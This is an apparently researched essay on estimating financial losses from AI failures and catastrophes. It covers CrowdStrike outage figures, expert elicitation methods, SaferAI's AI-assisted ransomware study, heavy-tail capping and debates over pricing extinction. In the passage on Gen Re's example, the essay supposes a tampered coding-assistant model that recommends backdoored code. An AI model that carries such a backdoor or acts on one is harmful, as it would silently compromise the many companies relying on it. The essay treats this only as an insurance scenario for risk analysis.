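Several firms estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage within weeks. The insurance firm Parametrix put the damage to Fortune 500 companies at about $5.4 billion (Claims Journal, 2024). According to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*, that figure excludes Microsoft, and Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also estimated the insured loss.

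| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Economic loss | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured loss | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured loss | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured loss | $300 million to $1 billion |

The insured estimates run from $300 million to $1.5 billion, a factor of five, even though everyone knew what had failed, when, and whose software it was. The economic estimates also differ, with Guidewire's highest figure well below what Parametrix calculated for the Fortune 500 alone. Since experts differ this much after an event, a range of 72 to 1 for a fault that hasn't happened yet isn't excessive.

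Artemis attributed the wide range of insured loss estimates partly to the many variations in policy terms. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted 4 to 12 hours, and many companies recovered before then. Assuming slightly longer outages could therefore move many companies from no claim to a large one.

Guy Carpenter's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage shows how modelers handle an event they didn't foresee. The firm searched existing catalogs of simulated cyber events for similar ones and adjusted them to match the affected Windows systems, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the outage. It then counted only insurance that pays for lost business and calculated the loss at several levels of intensity. None of the catalog events was directly comparable to the outage. Some modeling firms had considered only deliberate attacks, and a catastrophe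 model can't give a probability to a kind of event it leaves out.

The outage was also milder than a fault in a coding agent could be. It stopped computers from working but didn't corrupt or delete data, so Guy Carpenter rated the cost of restoring data as very low. Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice as much as the outage. CyberCube called the outage a "foreshock" and said a cyber catastrophe could cost more.

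### How AI faults differ from hurricanes

Physics limits how strong a hurricane can get, and storms change slowly enough for century-old weather records to remain useful. Loss estimates for AI agents have neither advantage. Attackers can also deliberately choose the most expensive target. An insurer can cover homes in both Florida and Japan because one hurricane won't hit both, but a software update can reach both places within minutes.

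Leung and colleagues point out that a fault in a shared model also has no obvious scale of severity, and no outside event such as a named storm to mark its start. By contrast, engineers can estimate how much damage a 120-mile-per-hour wind does to a wooden house because they can measure the wind. The lack of a similar measure or event is one reason nobody has created catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors in these bonds lose money when a disaster meets a condition set in advance. For AI, that condition could be an outage or a withdrawn update, but either may have little connection to how much companies lose.

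Measuring exposure is a more practical problem. Before Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers often knew only the total value of insured property in each state. A broker told Business Insurance (*Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew*, 2022) that data by county would have seemed "crazy granular". Insurers know even less about their exposure to AI. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same models, cloud services or data sources.

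Modelers have started to work on this. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube's Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts possible AI catastrophes into six families of events. The firm's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* recommends that modelers treat shared computing, cloud and model providers as possible points of failure.

Insurers could collect much of the missing exposure data by asking each customer which model and version its agents use, what the agents can change, whether they can reach the backups, and what happens if the model fails. The answers would narrow the estimates of what share of companies a failure would hit and how much it would cost each one, but insurers still would not know which faults the next update will bring.

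## Asking experts for the size of losses

The $30 million estimate for a permanent deletion depended on a guess that each customer would receive $40,000 in compensation. An analyst with no records of such payments can ask experts, such as lawyers, claims handlers and engineers who have restored lost databases. Researchers call this expert elicitation, and the nuclear power industry commonly uses it where data are scarce.

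Experts have biases too. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily remember an example, so an engineer who has just read about Replit's deleted database may overestimate how often such failures happen. Touzet and colleagues recommend using a formal procedure, training experts to estimate probabilities, and choosing a varied panel so that individual biases partly cancel out.

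### Breaking the loss into parts

Few people could estimate the total cost of a permanent deletion. But a lawyer can estimate how many customers would sue and for how much, and a finance director can estimate how many would leave. The analyst then combines their answers.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario only until an expert can estimate each part. Splitting it further has a drawback, because a fixed list of parts leaves out some ways a loss could happen that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate. Experts may also have different events in mind. If the lawyer assumes that the company admits fault and the finance director assumes that it doesn't, their combined estimate fits neither case.

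Errors also compound when estimates are multiplied. Suppose a loss is the product of three quantities, each of which could be three times too high or too low. At the same level of confidence, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 7 if the three errors are independent, and by a factor of 27 if they always go in the same direction.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") comes from ecology, where officials often have to make decisions about a species before anyone has good data on it. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) introduces the protocol for such cases, and *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) gives full instructions.

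Each expert first studies the scenario and answers alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, especially where they differ most. Afterwards each expert answers again in private and doesn't have to agree with the group. The analyst combines these final answers.

For every quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
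3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Letting experts choose a range and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence. The stated confidence can matter more than the range itself. Suppose an expert thinks a failure of the coding agent would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, with a best guess of $200,000. If the loss is lognormal and the best guess is its median, the average loss depends on the fourth answer as follows:

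| Stated confidence | σ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | $530,000 |
| 80% | 1.8 | $1.0 million |
| 50% | 3.4 | $68 million |

If an expert claims 90% confidence but deserves only 50%, the estimated average is too low by a factor of more than 100.

To combine the experts' answers, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each answer and run a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. Using one expert per run keeps related answers together. If an expert expects both more lawsuits and larger payments than the others do, the simulation doesn't combine that expert's estimate of lawsuits with another expert's estimate of payments.

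A single expert can have a large effect on the result. Suppose eight experts describe the coding agent's losses with the curve for system A from the first section, which averages $740,000, and a ninth uses the curve for system B, which averages $9 million. The combined average is $1.7 million, and the ninth expert accounts for more than four-fifths of the chance of a loss above $100 million. Using the median of the nine averages would give $740,000 and ignore the ninth expert. The experts can use the discussion round to find out whether the ninth knows something the others don't.

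### Weighting experts by their past answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. This method is called performance weighting, or the classical model, and Hemming presents it alongside IDEA in *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*.

For the coding agent, the test questions could ask what certain past outages cost. For each one, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The expert's weight is then the product of two scores:

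weight = calibration × information

Calibration measures whether about 5% of the true answers fall below the expert's 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th percentiles and the medians, 45% between the medians and the 95th percentiles, and 5% above the 95th percentiles. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. An expert whose calibration is too poor gets no weight.

Suppose Priya's ranges contain the true answer to 18 of 20 questions and Quentin's contain only 10. If Quentin's ranges had a 90% chance of containing each answer, he would do this badly about seven times in a million, so Cooke's method gives him almost no weight. If Priya expects an average loss of $740,000 and Quentin expects $9 million, equal weights give an estimate of $4.9 million, while Cooke's weights give about $740,000.

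Priya could still be wrong about the tail. Twenty questions can show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they can't test an estimate of the loss that only one failure in a thousand exceeds. Analysts also know the true cost of very few AI failures, so most of the questions would have to be about ordinary outages.

Murray and colleagues tried a check that takes less effort on one cybersecurity expert. They secretly altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, then asked him to review all twelve and warned him that some might be false. For example, they changed the chance that attackers could collect a victim's files from 90% to 25%. He disagreed with all three altered values. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and every altered number was a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether he would have noticed a false damage figure.

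### Nine experts on one ransomware attack

In December 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the first attempts to use this procedure for AI risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

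One of the nine covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs steal a company's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from industry reports. They assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through every step, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and copying the data. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives an overall chance of 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, with $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure is averaged over all victims, only about 30% of whom pay. These figures imply damage of about $100 million a year.

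The researchers then asked experts how each factor would change if the gangs had AI. They described the AI's ability by the hardest problem it could reliably solve in one of two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, the researchers asked every participant for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, including the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

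Murray and colleagues point out that this could simply be because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The baseline chance of breaking in was 60%, so even an expert who thought AI would make this step certain could multiply it by only 1.67. The number of gangs and the cost of an attack have no similar limit. Large disagreements about small probabilities are also easy to miss, since 0.1% and 1% look close but differ by a factor of ten.

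The experts' disagreements show why damage was hard to estimate. Some thought AI would help gangs find more valuable data or threaten victims more effectively, for example by threatening to harm hospital patients. Others replied that gangs already set their demands according to what a company can afford, and that asking for more might put it out of business. The experts also disagreed about recovery costs. AI could help a gang reach more of a company's systems, but most companies of this size have so few internal barriers that a gang with administrator rights can already reach nearly everything.

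The tests were also a poor guide to damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either test. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from experts having to guess what solving a cryptography puzzle implies about extortion, rather than from uncertainty about what attacks cost.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. To check whether this was true of the nine experts, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges were always wider when their best guesses were further from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

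This correlation measures agreement with the group, and the whole group could be wrong. But it is a reason to be careful with stated ranges, because the average loss depends heavily on them. Some experts also seemed tired or confused. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

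### How much of the uncertainty comes from damage

Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total annual damage across the nine models. They measured each factor's contribution by how much the distribution of total annual damage would change if they knew that factor exactly. If the bottleneck argument applied to these attacks, the damage factor would have accounted for most of the uncertainty.

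This is evidence against the bottleneck argument. Three of the four factors determine how often attacks succeed, so frequency probably contributes more to the uncertainty than damage does. The ranges for the ransomware model, assuming gangs have the best AI of late 2025, suggest the same thing. They come from a language model standing in for the experts:

| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
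|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost | $279,000 | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Ransom | $192,000 | $1.1 million | 6 |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $1.7 billion | 200 |

The two damage figures have the narrowest ranges. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, damage accounts for only about an eighth of the variance in the logarithm of the total.

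However, these ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. The scenario also fixes the size of the victim, which removes one of the main reasons costs differ. In the broader set of cyber claims that Verizon studied, a lognormal with a σ of 2.1 puts the 95th percentile at about 1,000 times the 5th, compared with 7 times for recovery costs in the table. The result therefore applies to expected annual damage from a narrowly defined attack, and it doesn't show that the cost of a single failure is easy to estimate.

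Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each of the four factors contributed to the increase in risk when attackers use AI. Because the factors are multiplied together, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase, so doubling the damage counts as much as doubling the number of attackers. The most important factor in one model could be irrelevant in another, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. They call their numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions.

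### Language models as estimators

Nine models with dozens of factors would have required thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could provide. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, for the eight models the experts didn't work on. They told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

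The researchers compared the language model with the nine experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so if the model's figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each half of the experts', its total would be an eighth of theirs. In some cases, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total was more than ten times the model's.

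Nobody knows the true values, so this comparison can't show which estimates were wrong. But three results give reason to trust the language model less on quantities. Its five simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the real experts did, perhaps because they were all the same model. The simulated specialists sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, even though, according to the prompt, the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The experts' ranges for the total also had heavier tails as AI became more capable, while the language model's ranges showed no clear pattern.

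On this evidence, a company could use a language model to estimate the chance that a backup fails, but it should still ask people how much its customers would sue for. Newer models may do better.

### How three figures can cut off the tail

Suppose two experts agree that the coding agent's median loss is $100,000. Maria puts the 95th percentile at $2.7 million and Tom puts it at $14 million. If losses are lognormal,

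σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

This gives a σ of 2 for Maria and 3 for Tom. Their curves are the same as those for systems A and B, with averages of $740,000 and $9 million. Tom's average is 12 times Maria's, although his high figure is only 5 times hers.

An analyst who fits a different curve to the same answers gets different averages. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its average is

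mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

They chose the PERT curve partly because its limits rule out impossible values. But a PERT curve for a loss can't have a 95th percentile more than about 3.5 times its median. Maria's 95th percentile is 27 times her median and Tom's is 140 times his, so no PERT curve fits either estimate.

The analyst could still fit one by treating $100,000 as the most likely loss instead of the median, and setting the lowest loss to zero:

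| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, lognormal | $740,000 | $9.0 million |
| Average loss, PERT | $1.0 million | $5.2 million |
| Largest possible loss, PERT | $5.8 million | $31 million |
| Chance of a larger loss, lognormal | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Share of the lognormal average from such losses | 49% | 86% |

Tom's average loss falls by more than 40%. Maria's rises, because the PERT curve raises her median from $100,000 to about $820,000. So the average can look reasonable even when the curve has removed every loss large enough to close the company.

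The PERT curve does less harm in SaferAI's study, where it describes uncertainty about average damage. The high figure for recovery costs without AI, for example, is only 2.3 times the best guess. But the study doesn't model how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues say this omission probably makes the total too low when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modeling the tail separately.

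A change in the width of a range can look like a change in risk. In two of the nine models, the language model's estimates implied that AI available in late 2025 would reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language model predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Similarly, if Tom replaced his high figure with Maria's, his average loss would fall from $9 million to $740,000, although the typical failure would cost the same.

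An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking about the tail directly. For example, the analyst can ask how many out of 100 failures that cost more than $1 million would cost more than $10 million. If the tail is Pareto, an answer of 5 implies an α of 1.3 and an average of $4.3 million for losses above $1 million. An answer of 10 or more implies an infinite average. An expert could easily hesitate between 5 and 10, and discussion is unlikely to settle the choice when nobody on the panel has seen 100 such failures.

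## Estimating losses larger than any on record

No AI fault has yet caused large losses at thousands of companies at once, and no insurer has paid for an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people. An analyst can still work out the most one party could lose, extend a fitted curve up to a known maximum, or describe a specific disaster and ask experts what it would cost. Loss records can't confirm the assumptions behind these methods, and economists disagree about whether the results are meaningful.

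### A limit that needs no probability

In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re showed how an insurer can limit a loss it cannot predict. In Gen Re's hypothetical example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies with a limit of $2 million each and collects $150 million a year in premiums. The insurer can estimate from its own records that about 200 customers will have an incident in an ordinary year, at an average cost of $250,000, so it expects to pay $50 million.

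Suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Insurers have no records of such an event. But the most this insurer could pay for it is

4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion

or 53 years of premiums. If the contracts set a lower limit of $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the maximum falls to $400 million. Adding the ordinary $50 million brings the total to three times the annual premium, which is about where reinsurers usually cap their own payments.

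The $400 million estimate is reliable only if the insurer knows which customers depend on which suppliers, because a supplier missing from its list could affect more than 4,000 customers. Even without a list, one event can't cost the insurer more than 10,000 × $100,000, or $1 billion.

Leung and colleagues include a limited maximum loss among their six conditions for a risk to be insurable. A lower limit in the contract meets that condition but doesn't reduce the damage. If the 4,000 companies lost $2 million each, the lower limit would shift $7.6 billion of the $8 billion loss from the insurer to them. Each company could instead lose $30 million, the cost of the permanent deletion in earlier sections, for a total of $120 billion. Some of that would fall on the companies' customers and lenders, and some probably on taxpayers, because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a government can't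 credibly promise not to help after a disaster.

A limit based on direct damage also leaves out how people react. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for only $56 billion. They attribute most of the total to fear, which changed consumer behavior. Insurers then withdrew terrorism coverage, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines.

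### Capping a heavy tail

When the tail index α is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the losses. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists natural limits. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and a war can't kill more people than are alive.

An analyst can apply such a limit by removing all losses above the cap from the distribution and rescaling the rest, or by counting each of those losses as equal to the cap, as an insurance policy limit does. Taleb and Cirillo propose a smoother method, which they call the dual distribution. The table shows the average loss under each method for a Pareto tail that starts at $1 million.

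| α | Cap | Remove larger losses | Count them at the cap | Dual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $1 billion | $4.5 million | $4.7 million | $4.5 million |
| 1.2 | $1 trillion | $5.6 million | $5.7 million | $5.6 million |
| 0.9 | $1 billion | $9 million | $11 million | $10 million |
| 0.9 | $1 trillion | $27 million | $31 million | $29 million |
| 0.7 | $1 billion | $16 million | $24 million | $21 million |
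| 0.7 | $1 trillion | $145 million | $208 million | $186 million |

The cap matters much more than the choice of method, though its effect is much smaller when α is above 1. Raising the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion adds about a quarter to the average when α is 1.2, but triples it when α is 0.9 and multiplies it by about nine when α is 0.7. When α is 0.9 and the cap is $1 trillion, two-thirds of the average comes from the one loss in 500 that exceeds $1 billion.

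We can't set the cap from loss records, because the Yahoo breaches exceeded the maximum that researchers had estimated from earlier breaches. For a single company, a good cap on shareholders' losses is the company's value. If the software company is worth $60 million and we count larger losses as $60 million, the average of its shareholders' losses above $1 million is $3.8 million when α is 1.2 and $9.1 million when α is 0.7. Losses to society have no comparable maximum, so someone has to choose the cap, and the average depends on that choice.

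### The dual-distribution method

Removing losses above the cap, or piling them up at it, puts a sudden break in the curve. Taleb and Cirillo avoid the break by stretching the losses until the maximum lies at infinity. With a lowest loss L and a highest possible loss H, each loss y becomes

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

If L is $1 million and H is $1 billion, a loss of $10 million becomes $10.05 million, one of $500 million becomes $693 million, and one of $999 million becomes $6.9 billion. Losses far below the maximum hardly change, so the stretched data have almost the same tail index as the original data.

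Because the stretched losses have no upper limit, the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them in the usual way, even if the fitted curve has an infinite average. Converting the curve back to the original scale gives a finite average:

mean = L + (H − L) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), where k = αβ/H

Here β is the scale of the fitted curve and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

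*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the method to 565 conflicts and mass killings since the first century, with each death toll scaled to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. For events with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale, α was about 0.63. The recorded events killed 17.7 million people on average, but the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Raising the maximum possible death toll from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

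To test whether missing records affected the result, Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts 100,000 times. α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases. They could not test the curve beyond the deadliest conflict in their data relative to population, which killed about 19% of humanity. Roughly three-fifths of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share, and the method assumes that the curve keeps its shape from 19% to 100%.

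*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, the study of 72 epidemics described earlier, uses the same method. The method is difficult to apply to AI because it still needs an estimate of α. Cirillo and Taleb had hundreds of wars to estimate it from, but an analyst of AI catastrophes would have to borrow it from another field. Values of 1.2 and 0.7 are both within the range of published cyber estimates, and switching between them changes the average in the table by a factor of up to 33.

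### Naming a disaster and costing it

Insurers already estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. In 2024, a US government program asked them what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive cesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. With those details, an insurer can check which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. The program asked only for the size of the losses, so insurers didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was.

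*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI and adding probabilities. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The first group would then publish the results and write the next scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers, but they don't estimate the cost. If experts expected between 50 and 1,000 deaths, those deaths would cost between $685 million and $13.7 billion at the US government's value of $13.7 million per statistical life. If the ratio of wider economic damage to direct damage were the same as after September 11, the total would be between $1.8 billion and $37 billion. That range is wide, but a toxicologist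 or an economist could dispute each assumption behind it separately.

Describing a scenario in detail makes its cost easier to estimate but its probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any attack of roughly that kind, so someone has to decide which attacks the scenario represents. Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely, although adding details can only reduce its probability.

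A list of scenarios also leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those known only to God. Writing more scenarios moves some disasters from the third group to the second, but nobody can tell how many remain. Their proposal is still better than treating the worst past event as the worst possible one, a habit they call the Lucretius problem.

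### Can anyone put a probability on it?

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. Gen Re illustrates the difference with two urns, an idea it takes from Daniel Ellsberg. The first contains one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so the chance of drawing amber is one in 20. The second is made of frosted glass and contains 20 marbles in an unknown mix of the two colors. Gen Re classes the tampered coding assistant as uncertainty, like the second urn. A computer model will still produce a probability for it, but that number comes from assuming a distribution that nobody has estimated.

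Ellsberg used urns to show that people treat known and unknown odds differently. Suppose one urn is half amber and half blue, and another has an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whether the winning color is amber or blue, because they want to avoid unknown odds. No single probability explains both choices, since amber and blue would each have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn.

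Carpenter and colleagues think AI is harder still, because we can't even list the possible events, which Knight assumed we could.

Bayesians reply that a probability describes how strongly someone believes something, so it doesn't require a record of past events. They add that every decision implies a probability. Suppose Gen Re's insurer charges the 4,000 customers an extra $400 a year each to cover the tampered assistant. It would collect $1.6 million a year and might have to pay out $400 million. Leaving aside expenses and profit, $400 is enough only if the chance of the event is below 0.4% a year. An insurer that sells at this price is acting as if the chance is that low, and one that refuses is acting as if it is higher. The insurer can limit the payment in the contract without a probability, but it still needs one to decide whether $400 is enough.

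I think the Bayesians are right about this, but their argument doesn't make the probability any less uncertain. Selling at $400 is equally consistent with a chance of 0.3% and one in a million. If informed people's estimates range from 0.01% to 2% a year, the break-even price ranges from $10 to $2,000 per customer, and reporting only the middle of that range would hide how uncertain the price is. An insurer could reasonably charge $2,000 or decline to sell.

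Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, takes a similar position in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He accepts that Knight's kind of uncertainty makes expected values harder to use for catastrophes, but argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for how much is at stake.

### The dismal theorem

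Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes, comparing costs and benefits breaks down even if we do use probabilities. His argument starts from the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to someone poor than to someone rich. In the usual formula, its value is proportional to

c^(−η)

where c is consumption compared with today and η measures how much people dislike risk. With η at 2, a person whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much.

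If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread we know, extreme falls are so rare that they hardly affect the average value of a future dollar. In practice we have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for the error in that estimate turns the bell curve into Student's t, a similar-looking curve with heavier tails.

For example, suppose the chance that consumption falls by a factor of e^s is proportional to 1/s^10. At s = 5, consumption is 1/148 of today's, and at s = 10 it is about 1/22,000. The larger fall is about 1,000 times less likely, but an extra dollar after it is worth 22,000 times as much as today. At s = 20, the fall is another 1,000 times less likely, and an extra dollar is worth 485 million times as much as today. The average value of an extra dollar therefore grows without limit as larger falls are included, and society should apparently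 give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future. More data lowers the estimated chance of extreme falls, but never enough to make the average finite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization has in effect died. He derives the minimum from λ, the value society puts on avoiding its own end, in multiples of a year's consumption. When η is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. That is about 1% if λ is 100, roughly the figure for one person's statistical life, and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000. Under the dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed future dollar increases without limit as λ increases. Weitzman is more interested in the finite answer than in the infinity. The finite answer is very large and depends on a minimum nobody knows how to choose. The capped averages have the same problem when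 α is below 1.

William Nordhaus, whose own models recommended gradual cuts in emissions, replied that the theorem applies only in special cases. In Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he shows with a simplified version that a heavy tail isn't enough. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, the expected result is finite as long as

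η < k + 2

It is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and η is 3.5. It becomes infinite only if the tail is very heavy or people dislike risk very strongly.

Nordhaus also objects to a formula in which zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose we could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under this formula, we should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000, which no real society would do. He adds that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect our choice, however bad they are. Finally, he examined two sets of historical collapses in consumption and found that their tails weren't heavy enough for the theorem to apply. This is his weakest argument, because the historical record can't include a collapse that ended civilization.

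*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), which answers an earlier version of these objections, points out that Nordhaus uses the same formula in his own models. Those models also assume that damage rises with the square of temperature, which economists chose largely because it was familiar. Other formulas match the damage from mild warming equally well but lead to much larger recommended cuts in emissions, so the moderate answer also depends on a guess about extremes.

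Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss is a reason to doubt the formula before spending the world's income to prevent it, but a finite answer can, as Weitzman argues, depend almost entirely on how someone chose to limit the worst case. Neither point matters much for most AI failures, because Weitzman exempts losses that affect only a small part of what a person or society owns, such as a deleted customer database. His theorem is relevant to AI only for catastrophes that could reduce the consumption of a whole society.

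### Putting a price on mass death and extinction

The judge Richard Posner tried to estimate the cost of such catastrophes in the early 2000s. Reason reported that he put the cost of a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion ($1,000 trillion), valuing each life at $7 million and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. According to Mises Daily, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. By these estimates, the death of everyone would cost less than the death of 100 million Americans. The extinction figure comes to less than $100,000 for each person then alive, compared with $10 million for each victim of the attack.

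An article reposted by the blog Afflictor describes another of Posner's calculations, which multiplies the value of a life by an estimate of the Earth's future population. The result is $336 quadrillion, or 560 times the $600 trillion figure. Mises Daily considered the smaller figure absurd because no one can put a dollar value on the human race. The gap between the two figures is a more practical objection, since a cost-benefit analysis could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

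Multiplying today's US value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, by 8.2 billion people gives about $112,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay or receive that much. As noted earlier, this measure is little help with risks this large. After extinction, there would also be nobody left to bear the loss or be compensated for it.

The same value is more useful for small reductions in risk, because that is what it measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses $10 million per life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones's rule for how much to spend is

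s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of national income to spend. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%. In Jones's full model, the best share is 15.8% with his standard assumptions and averages more than 8% across simulations with varied ones. It can also be zero, mostly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

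These results place no value on future generations, so they don't depend on how much unborn people matter. Shulman and Thornley make the same argument about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. But Jones had to assume both the risk and how well spending reduces it, and there are no data on AI catastrophes to check either assumption.

The answer can also depend strongly on the formula for people's welfare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a society with a fairly mild dislike of risk should give up at least 70% of a year's consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. A society with a stronger dislike of risk would either refuse to build the AI system at all or give up nearly everything to remove the danger.

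Counting future people makes the range even wider. In Leigh's terms, an ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while and then people recover, whereas extinction removes everything that would have followed. The value of that lost future depends on the discount rate. At 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, while at 1% it counts for about 145.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything. Derek Parfit thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99%, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Alexandrie and Eden reply in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that standard population models don't give preventing extinction this special priority. Loss data can't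 resolve either disagreement, so a single dollar figure for extinction mostly reflects its author's position on both.

### Deciding without a price

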